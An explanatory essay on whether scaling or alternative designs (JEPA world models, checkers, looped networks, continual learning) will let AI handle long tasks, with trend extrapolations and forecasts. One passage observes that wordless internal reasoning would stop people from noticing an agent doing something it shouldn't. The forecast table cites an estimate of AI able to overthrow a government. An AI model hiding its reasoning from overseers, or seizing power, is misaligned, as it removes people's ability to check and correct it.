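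Planning in outline first, as ABSTRIPS did in the 1970s, shortens the search. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA published in March, could still plan only over short horizons. In April, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) added longer-range predictors that supply subgoals to the short-range one. In October, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026), from AMI Labs and several universities, gave each level its own representation of the world.

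In one test, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The lowest level predicts a moment ahead, including the robot's posture. Each higher level predicts twice as far as the one below it and learns to drop whatever it cannot predict at that distance. Leg positions change too fast to predict that far ahead, so the third level retains mainly the robot's location and the layout of the maze. This level searches for a route to the goal in coarse steps. The first state on that route becomes the target for the second level, which plans how to reach it. The first state in that plan becomes the target for the lowest level, which chooses the leg movements. After the robot moves a little, the program plans again.

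The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, but fell to 63% with four. Part of the gain came from a better measure of distance. In the lowest level's description, nearly all places far from the goal are equally distant from it, so the search can't tell which moves bring it closer. In the higher levels, the distance rises smoothly along the corridors. A one-level planner using those higher-level distances reached at most 31%, so dividing the route into subgoals mattered too.

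The extra levels did not always help. Three levels did badly on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train the third. With real robot video, the encoder at first captured the background but not the arm. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to identify which action linked two images. However, they only compared its planned movements with a person's, and left trials on a physical robot for later.

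*WARP-JEPA* (November 2026) trains a network to suggest promising actions to a planner of this kind. This made whole runs 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on long tasks and raised success by up to 33.3 percentage points. The paper also notes that a wrong subgoal at the top level can misdirect the levels below.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that people use "world model" to cover every shortcoming of current AI. She thinks it is unclear what such a model should represent, or whether a model of physical reality would lead to general intelligence, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on the race to build world models (蒋, 2026). The article also quotes LeCun, who says he cannot imagine an intelligent agent that can't predict the consequences of its actions.

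LeCun's point is a good argument for prediction, but a language model can also predict consequences, in words. Those predictions may be unreliable. The same article describes a 2024 study in which a model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour.

The tests so far involve robots and mazes, so they provide little evidence about work like the online shop's. A photograph cannot show that customers trust a checkout, and internet video is a poor source for learning how a payment service treats repeated requests. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) adds that a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers that people and other software cannot readily interpret, which would make it hard for an engineer to review a plan. AMI Labs was still in a "research and building phase" in September, according to ClawBeat's *World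 model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Hybrids of neural networks and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn well from examples but apply rules poorly to cases unlike those they have seen. In an early demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers that ended in 0. It then failed to copy numbers that ended in 1. An ordinary program can copy both, because it stores the number in a variable and copies whatever the variable contains. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed combining learning with explicit symbols, a large store of knowledge and a reasoning system that keeps track of how the world is changing.

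Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests can check his diagnosis on current models, since the performance of a system that applies rules should not depend on what the objects are called. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. The weakness is real, but it has shrunk quickly without a switch to a hybrid design.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, and propose using them as sources of approximate knowledge and candidate plans. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats their explanation that models appeared to succeed either because the subgoals in those tasks hardly interacted or because a person kept prompting until the model produced an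 acceptable plan.

In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics examines it. One critic might simulate the plan to check that each action is possible at that point, while another checks the cost against a budget. The software sends the errors they find to the model, which proposes a new plan. This repeats until every critic that enforces a hard requirement accepts the plan. If those critics are sound, meaning they never accept a faulty plan, the whole system is sound too, however unreliable the model is.

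In the paper's block-stacking case study, GPT-4 solved 82% of the problems with up to 15 rounds of feedback, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names. A checker can reject bad plans, but the model still has to produce the good ones. If a model gets 95% of steps right and is told only that its plan failed, 15 independent attempts will include a correct 50-step plan about 70% of the time, but a correct 100-step plan only about 8% of the time. Critics that identify the faulty step do better, because the model can keep the steps before it.

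The main objection is that a sound critic, like Lean, needs an exact description of the task, and anyone who wrote one for the shop's software would probably leave something out. A language model can help draft the description, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, but a mistake in the draft could lead the critic to accept a bad plan.

Both sides cite today's agents as evidence. In a 2025 essay, Marcus wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run Python code. Supporters of scaling can reply that the models learned when to use Python, and that nobody designed Python to make up for a weakness in neural networks.

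Agents that write proofs in Lean match Kambhampati's design almost exactly, with Lean's kernel as the sound critic. Coding agents fit it less well, because a faulty program can pass its tests. Neither comes close to what Marcus proposed in 2020, because the model has to supply knowledge that Lean and Python don't contain, namely which lemmas are worth proving and information about the shop.

On planning problems, language models keep nearly all of their ability without a checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the best conventional planner without any feedback on its plans, so Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds. He has argued that reinforcement learning builds a checker's verdicts into the model during training. This fairly describes how reasoning models learn to plan, but it also means that they can later plan without a checker, though they still need one for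 very long proofs.

### Networks that reason in loops

A chain of thought gives a transformer more rounds of computation, but the model has to write out in words everything it carries forward. Recurrent designs instead run the same layers repeatedly on an internal state, which adds depth without adding parameters.

In June 2025, Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, a slow module for planning and a fast module for details take turns updating the model's internal state. The model then produces a draft answer and a score that determines whether it stops or refines the draft in another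 round.

Sapient reported 41% on public puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, measured 32% on hidden ones and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It then changed parts of the system one at a time to find out what produced the score. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points. Refining the answer mattered far more. A single round added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

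HRM also had less general skill than its score suggests. It trained on the worked examples that came with the test puzzles, and it still scored 31% when ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles. The model identifies each puzzle by a code number learned in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. ARC Prize concluded that training in effect stores a small program for each puzzle in the network.

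*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters. TRM updates a scratch state several times using the question, the current answer and the scratch state itself, then uses the result to update the answer. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The Sudoku version calls the network 21 times per round, so a puzzle can pass through 672 layers. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On a set of very hard Sudokus, it scored 87.4%, compared with HRM's 55.0%.

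Looping seems to help in different ways on different puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM reached most of its final accuracy on the first pass, and that voting among 1,000 samples added nearly 11 points. TRM scored zero when given the wrong code number for a puzzle. On ARC, then, looping helps mainly during training. Sudoku is closer to long-horizon reasoning, because each digit limits the others. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) cites evidence that TRM keeps solving more hard Sudokus when it runs for far more rounds than in training.

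Glass and colleagues also give the latest evidence on whether a hierarchy is necessary. Their November 2026 model has a single internal state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and it reads its answer only from the slow ones. With the same number of parameters as TRM, it scored 3.8 points higher on the Sudokus and beat TRM's published ARC scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points. The design seems to help because the fast calculations reach the answer only gradually, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training puzzles.

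When TRM appeared, it beat much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these tests, but that comparison was soon out of date. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. In December of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% at about $16 a puzzle. Tiny models still perform unusually well for their size, but they need separate training for each kind of puzzle and cannot read instructions.

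Other researchers have tried to bring internal reasoning into language models. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues fed the model's final internal state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. With this method, the small model GPT-2 solved 97.0% of a set of logic problems that require searching among several paths, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its reasoning. Unlike a sentence, which usually commits to one next step, an internal state can represent several at once. On school-level maths problems, however, the method scored 34.1%, below the 42.9% for written reasoning.

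Reasoning without words has two drawbacks on long tasks. A model that never writes down its results loses the protection that writing gives against small internal disturbances. People also can't read the reasoning to notice that an agent has misunderstood the job or is doing something it shouldn't. Designers can reduce both problems by having the model write out its conclusions every so often.

### Learning on the job

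An agent that has worked at an online shop for a month has the same weights as on its first day. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that this is a major reason language models cannot replace employees. He compared improving a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would play well on the first try, however good the instructions became.

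METR's comparison of newcomers with regular maintainers suggests that experience can make repairs at least five times faster. An agent that never learns remains a newcomer, which is a serious handicap on a project that lasts months, although the agent's speed may partly compensate.

Notes can also replace some experience. Ten lessons a day, at 50 tokens each, come to about 180,000 tokens in a year, which fits in a large context window. The harder problems are that the agent has to recognise when a lesson applies, and that some skills are hard to put into words.

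Several designs let a model change while people are using it. Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni's *Titans* (2024) adds a small network that serves as a memory and learns as it reads. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes, its update is

M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇L

where M is the memory's connection strengths, L is its error in recalling the new text, ∇L is the direction that would increase that error fastest, θ sets the size of the correction, and α is the share of old memory that fades. Surprising text produces a large error and so a large change. The researchers reported that the design worked on texts of more than 2 million tokens, but their tests mostly involved finding and combining facts, which is easier than learning a job.

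Other methods change the main model. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that on ARC-like puzzles, temporarily training a model on a puzzle's examples works better than placing them in its context. Much of the success of HRM and TRM comes from the same effect. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model rewrite new passages as training material for itself. After training on that material, it correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without rereading them, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone.

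As that model learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is the main technical objection to continual learning. Safety testing is also difficult, because the model a company tests would later change in thousands of different workplaces. Developers can limit both problems by keeping what a model learns in a separate module that they can inspect or remove, though this limits how deeply the new knowledge can affect the model's reasoning.

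None of these experiments covers close to a month of work. A direct test would have an agent learn from one company's software for three months, then compare its repairs with those of a fresh copy that had only the first agent's notes. If the two did equally well, the case for continual learning would be much weaker.

### How far each proposal has come

| Proposal | Hardest demonstrations | Use in mainstream systems |
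|---|---|---|
| Joint-embedding world models | Short robot tasks with subgoals from people; simulated mazes | Little so far |
| Language models with checkers | Formal proofs of tens of thousands of lines; large coding tasks | Routine in mathematics and software |
| Looped networks | Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles | Repeated refinement, but usually in words or code |
| Reasoning in internal states | Short logic and maths problems | Mostly experimental |
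| Learning during use | Grid puzzles, facts from short passages, recall from long texts | Mostly notes and retrieval instead |

Only checkers have been shown to work on long tasks at scale. They were also the easiest to adopt, because developers can attach a checker to a finished language model. Refinement spread in a similar way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) cites TRM as an example, and a coding agent also uses refinement when it runs its tests and revises the program. ARC Prize also gave an award to SOAR, which trains a language model on records of its own search for programs and reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

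A design that replaces the language model has to learn about payments, accounts and customers from some other source. This puts LeCun's approach at a disadvantage in office work, but much less so in robotics, where text is a poor guide to how hard to grip a cup. Few companies have spent nearly as much on these designs as on language models, so their modest results are weak evidence of what they could do with the same resources.

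Researchers have also combined these approaches. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) treats a whole robot skill as one action and joins a JEPA to symbolic abstractions. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system matched or beat other systems with about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests.

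## Will scaling current architectures close the remaining gap?

No proposed replacement for current architectures has yet matched language models on long tasks, and AI companies are spending most of their money on improving their existing models. They train them on more data, give them more reinforcement learning and let them work longer on each task. Supporters point to the growth of time horizons and to signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Sceptics answer that training gets less efficient as tasks get longer, that spending can't keep growing at this rate, and that progress on checkable work carries over poorly to other work.

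### Extending the trend

In May 2026, METR could measure time horizons of up to about 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away from 16. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away. METR's original estimate was that horizons double every seven months, while Kinniment and colleagues put the figure at 3.6 months in November. By then the strongest models had reached about 40 hours, which gives a second starting point:

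| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 months (May 2027) | 25 months (June 2028) |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | 24 months (May 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months (June 2027) | 20 months (July 2028) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 14 months (January 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |

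The starting point hardly affects the projected dates, but the doubling time shifts the date for tasks that take a working year by about two years. These dates are for a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, models will reach 80% reliability at any given task length 3.3 doublings after they reach 50%, which adds a year at the faster rate and almost two at the slower one.

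Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said a huge weakness of their earlier method was that they could not tell which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

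The main objection to extrapolating is that the recent growth may have had a temporary cause. Until 2024, developers used little of their computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than the total. Suppose total computation quadruples every year while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years. The computation used for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth must slow to nearly the same rate as the total. Some forecasters therefore expected horizons to return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027.

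Progress on long tasks has not slowed so far. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 estimate is about 110 days. METR changed its tasks between these estimates, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and progress may still slow in 2027.

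### AI research done by AI

Growth could also speed up if AI takes over the work of improving AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how far this had gone, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computation and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of its models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

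At face value, AI alone is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its previous rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure and stresses that it means more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Employees also need computation for their experiments, so not all extra productivity turns into faster progress.

The public cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3. The scores also cover only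 well-specified tasks, and on some benchmarks they are close to the maximum.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some independent support. METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This was a pilot with one task, and a script's running time is very easy to measure, but it does show that newer models can make researchers considerably faster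 than slightly older ones did.

Anthropic's policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

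### Does the acceleration feed itself?

A one-off doubling of the pace would make the dates in the table earlier, but a pace that kept increasing would make the table useless. Which happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the research done per month, and each takes 1.6 times as much research as the last. If the first took 12 months, the second would take 9.6 and the third 7.7. If each instead took 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19, even though AI would be doing more and more of the work.

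In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but he has changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. Some economists had argued that extra research labour, human or artificial, would achieve little without more computation for experiments. Anthropic's speed-up counts against the strong version of that view, because the company's computation did not start growing faster. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computation will slow progress later, and some useful methods may emerge only in larger training runs. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

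METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The feedback loop is therefore incomplete, and nobody has observed how it behaves without people.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives the fullest argument that AI will soon complete the full loop of AI research. He thinks this research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have become good at, which involves combining known ideas from different areas and trying a huge number of possibilities. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since the main ideas were already in circulation. Mathematicians also want new concepts, which current models rarely supply,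 but AI companies mostly want whatever makes a model work better and don't need a theory of why.

Cindy Wu objected that someone has to decide what "better" means, and that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't exploit. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which compared datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in learning from text than better architectures did. Most of the improvements in data came from filtering and from machine-written text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

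His reply is convincing for text prediction, which a computer can score exactly. It is weaker for long-horizon work, because measuring good judgement over a six-month project would take six months. A quicker measure might work, but somebody would first have to show that it predicts the six-month result.

### One bit per attempt

Ordinary training on text gives a model feedback on every token, while a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt gives it a single result. Ord worked out what this implies in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The information in one result, measured in bits, is at most

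H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. At a 1% chance of success it is only 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and learns little from failing again.

Suppose an agent writes a million tokens while moving an online shop to a new payment service, and the only training signal is whether the tests pass at the end. That result provides at most one bit of information, whereas a million tokens of ordinary text would provide a million bits if the model learned one bit from each token. Ord estimated that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

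The problem gets worse as tasks lengthen. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year. If the tokens used per attempt grow in proportion, a developer needs ten times the computation each year to make the same number of attempts at the longest tasks. If its computation only quadruples each year, the number of attempts it can make falls by 60% a year.

But a bit of information about whether a task succeeded can improve a model far more than a bit about the next word in a web page. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits about success, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose about fivefold. The model already had most of the knowledge it needed and was learning how to use it.

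Developers can also get more than one bit of feedback from a long attempt by using a critic or the hundreds of small tests that the shop's agent may run along the way. These methods work best where partial progress is easy to recognise.

The bigger uncertainty is whether models need to practise on full-length tasks. An agent that learns to keep notes, test its work and reconsider its assumptions on ten-hour jobs may do the same on a 200-hour job. Ord's argument would then be much weaker, because developers could keep training on shorter tasks, which are quicker to repeat. The argument would still hold if longer jobs require skills that shorter ones never exercise, such as noticing after a month that the goal was wrong. AI companies could test this by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on tasks of up to a day and the other on longer tasks, and then comparing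 them on tasks that take several weeks. No company has published such a comparison.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a model needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve as much as it did with 100 times as much thinking. More thinking is cheaper at first, but users then pay for it on every task.

### Can the spending continue?

Long runs are already expensive. Patel cites OpenAI's figures on researchers' use of its coding agents. The top tenth of users each used about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer of 2026 and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $1.75 million. An AI company may find that worthwhile for its best researchers, but the online shop would not.

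Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. A job that only the richest companies can afford today may therefore be cheap in two years. Falling prices help users who don't need the latest abilities more than they help companies at the frontier, which have to pay for the longest runs while they are still expensive.

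Slower growth in computation would affect the trend more directly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued that the growth rate of time horizons should be proportional to that of computation. If computation went from quadrupling to doubling every year, horizons that had doubled every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months. Using OpenAI's own projections for its computation, they calculated that an 80% horizon of one month might arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

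Their model assumes that better algorithms come from spending more on computation, which rules out AI speeding up research by itself. That was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer holds at Anthropic if METR is right about the company.

Money for scaling has not started to run out either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That growth has to stop fairly soon, because a company with $100 billion in revenue that grew eightfold every year would overtake the whole world economy, at roughly $120 trillion, in less than three and a half years. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), a conversation with the chip analyst, Dwarkesh Patel expected total investment in AI to pass $10 trillion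 by the end of the decade, and the two discussed whether the borrowing could cause a debt crisis.

So a slowdown is likely at some point, and what matters is how much AI can do by then. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they reach a working year in 2028, probably before funding runs short, but if they double every seven months, they reach it in 2030, when funding may already have run short.

### New abilities or old ones?

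Reinforcement learning might only make a model better at using what it learned from text. If so, further training would eventually stop adding abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by comparing models before and after such training, with many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts, often a few hundred. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so a model can already have an ability despite a low score on the first attempt.

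Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The two results are consistent if short training mainly draws out abilities the model already has and longer training adds some new ones. However, both groups studied models far smaller than those companies now sell.

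The distinction matters less for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose training teaches a model no new kind of step and only raises its accuracy on each step from 90% to 99.9%. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from about one in 38,000 to 90%, and nobody could have used the original model for the job. The sceptics' point matters more for knowledge and judgement that the model never picked up from text. For example, a more reliable agent still won't know that the shop's accountant closes the books on Fridays.

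### Work without a clear test

The sceptics' best evidence is probably that success on tests carries over only weakly to real work. Besides the figures from inside OpenAI and Google, this evidence includes a test in which Epoch AI had six models attempt tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. More reinforcement learning will not automatically close this gap, because such work can seldom be checked quickly and reliably.

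Patel accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can help solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. Yet he argues that it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, because general improvements in learning methods help with every kind of task. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and people now use them for many other tasks. METR's reviewers also rate the best models higher on tasks that need judgement than they did a year ago. Such abilities are improving, but from a lower level, and no measurements yet show how fast.

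### What forecasters expect

METR's report led many forecasters to revise their estimates in November 2026. Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used several methods, such as extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do, and most pointed to 2027 or 2028. Mowshowitz relays the estimate of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wants companies to pause, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) and gives his own in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Patel recorded a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had polled a larger panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026); superforecasters are people with an excellent record in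 forecasting tournaments.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers alone outperform the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | AI powerful enough to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion puts AI above every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
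| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Expert panel | The same | Median 2050 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's and Christiano's estimates assume that companies do not deliberately slow down, while the panel's assume that the milestone arrives this century. The panel also answered months before METR's report and the autumn proofs, and a single hard-to-automate occupation would delay its milestone. These differences explain some of the twenty-year gap between the panel's estimate and Patel's, but probably not most of it.

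Patel used to expect superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically everything, to take at least most of a decade. He changed his mind in about three months, mainly because AI was progressing so quickly in mathematics. Erdil has seen the same results but doubts that a fixed stock of chips and data can support, say, ten years of progress in six months. He thinks a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research this much is unlikely, given how little evidence there is for it. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

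The best-known critics of language models base their arguments on how the models are designed. LeCun thinks that text cannot teach a system how the world responds to actions. Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* in September 2025 that the disappointing GPT-5 had shown the limits of pure scaling, and called again for hybrids with explicit symbols and world models. The same month Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel that language models were a dead end. In his view, they imitate what people write, have no real goals and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. Marcus and Sutton made these arguments before the mathematical results of 2026, which weaken the case that language models can only imitate. Sutton's point about learning from experience still holds for today's agents.

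### How good were earlier forecasts?

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she was guessing more than 100. The figure reported in November was about 40 hours, so her January median was clearly too low. Her March guess now looks too high, since a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the horizon only to about 50 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough because both guesses concerned METR's older kind of task.

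Greenblatt has also both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR measured a little over two hours for GPT-5 that month. According to Mowshowitz, he then expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's figures suggest about 1.7.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecast that moves this much in response to one report could move back after the next. In August the project's timelines barely changed, and even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

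The critics' specific predictions about what language models would never do have held up much worse than their broader complaint that models remain unreliable in ways that surprise their users. In January 2022, LeCun said that no text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Also in 2022, Marcus listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mostly refutes that prediction, although it does not cover every proof.

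Over the past two years, extrapolating the trend has predicted progress better than arguments about what current architectures cannot do. The extrapolations were still often off by a factor of two or three, which is four to six months of progress at the current rate.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the dispute is about what "scaling" means. When LeCun and Marcus criticise it, they usually mean training larger language models on more text. Few people now argue that this alone is enough. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools such as Lean. Supporters of scaling count all of these as scaling, because the underlying model is still a transformer and the gains grow with computation. Marcus counts the tools as evidence for hybrid systems, so both sides can cite the same successful coding agent as support for their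 view.

Sutton is hard to place in either camp. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computation always outperform the alternatives in the end. He objects to language models because they depend on human text, but he would happily scale a system that learns from its own experience.

Patel and Kokotajlo expect current models to become good enough at research to find whatever is missing, which might be a way to keep learning on the job or a new design. So they, too, do not strictly claim that current architectures will close the gap. If models found the missing piece in 2028, that could support both LeCun's view of the architecture and Patel's predicted date.

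Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The dispute between Ord's critics and supporters depends on whether practice on day-long tasks prepares a model for month-long ones. Naam and the forecasters he criticises disagree about how well benchmark horizons predict performance on real projects. OpenAI and Google could largely settle this by timing their own staff on the tasks they delegate and counting the impossible requests. A return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, despite rising spending, would support the view that reinforcement learning gave horizons a temporary boost. If horizons kept doubling every three or four months after spending levelled off, that would be hard to explain unless AI was improving itself.
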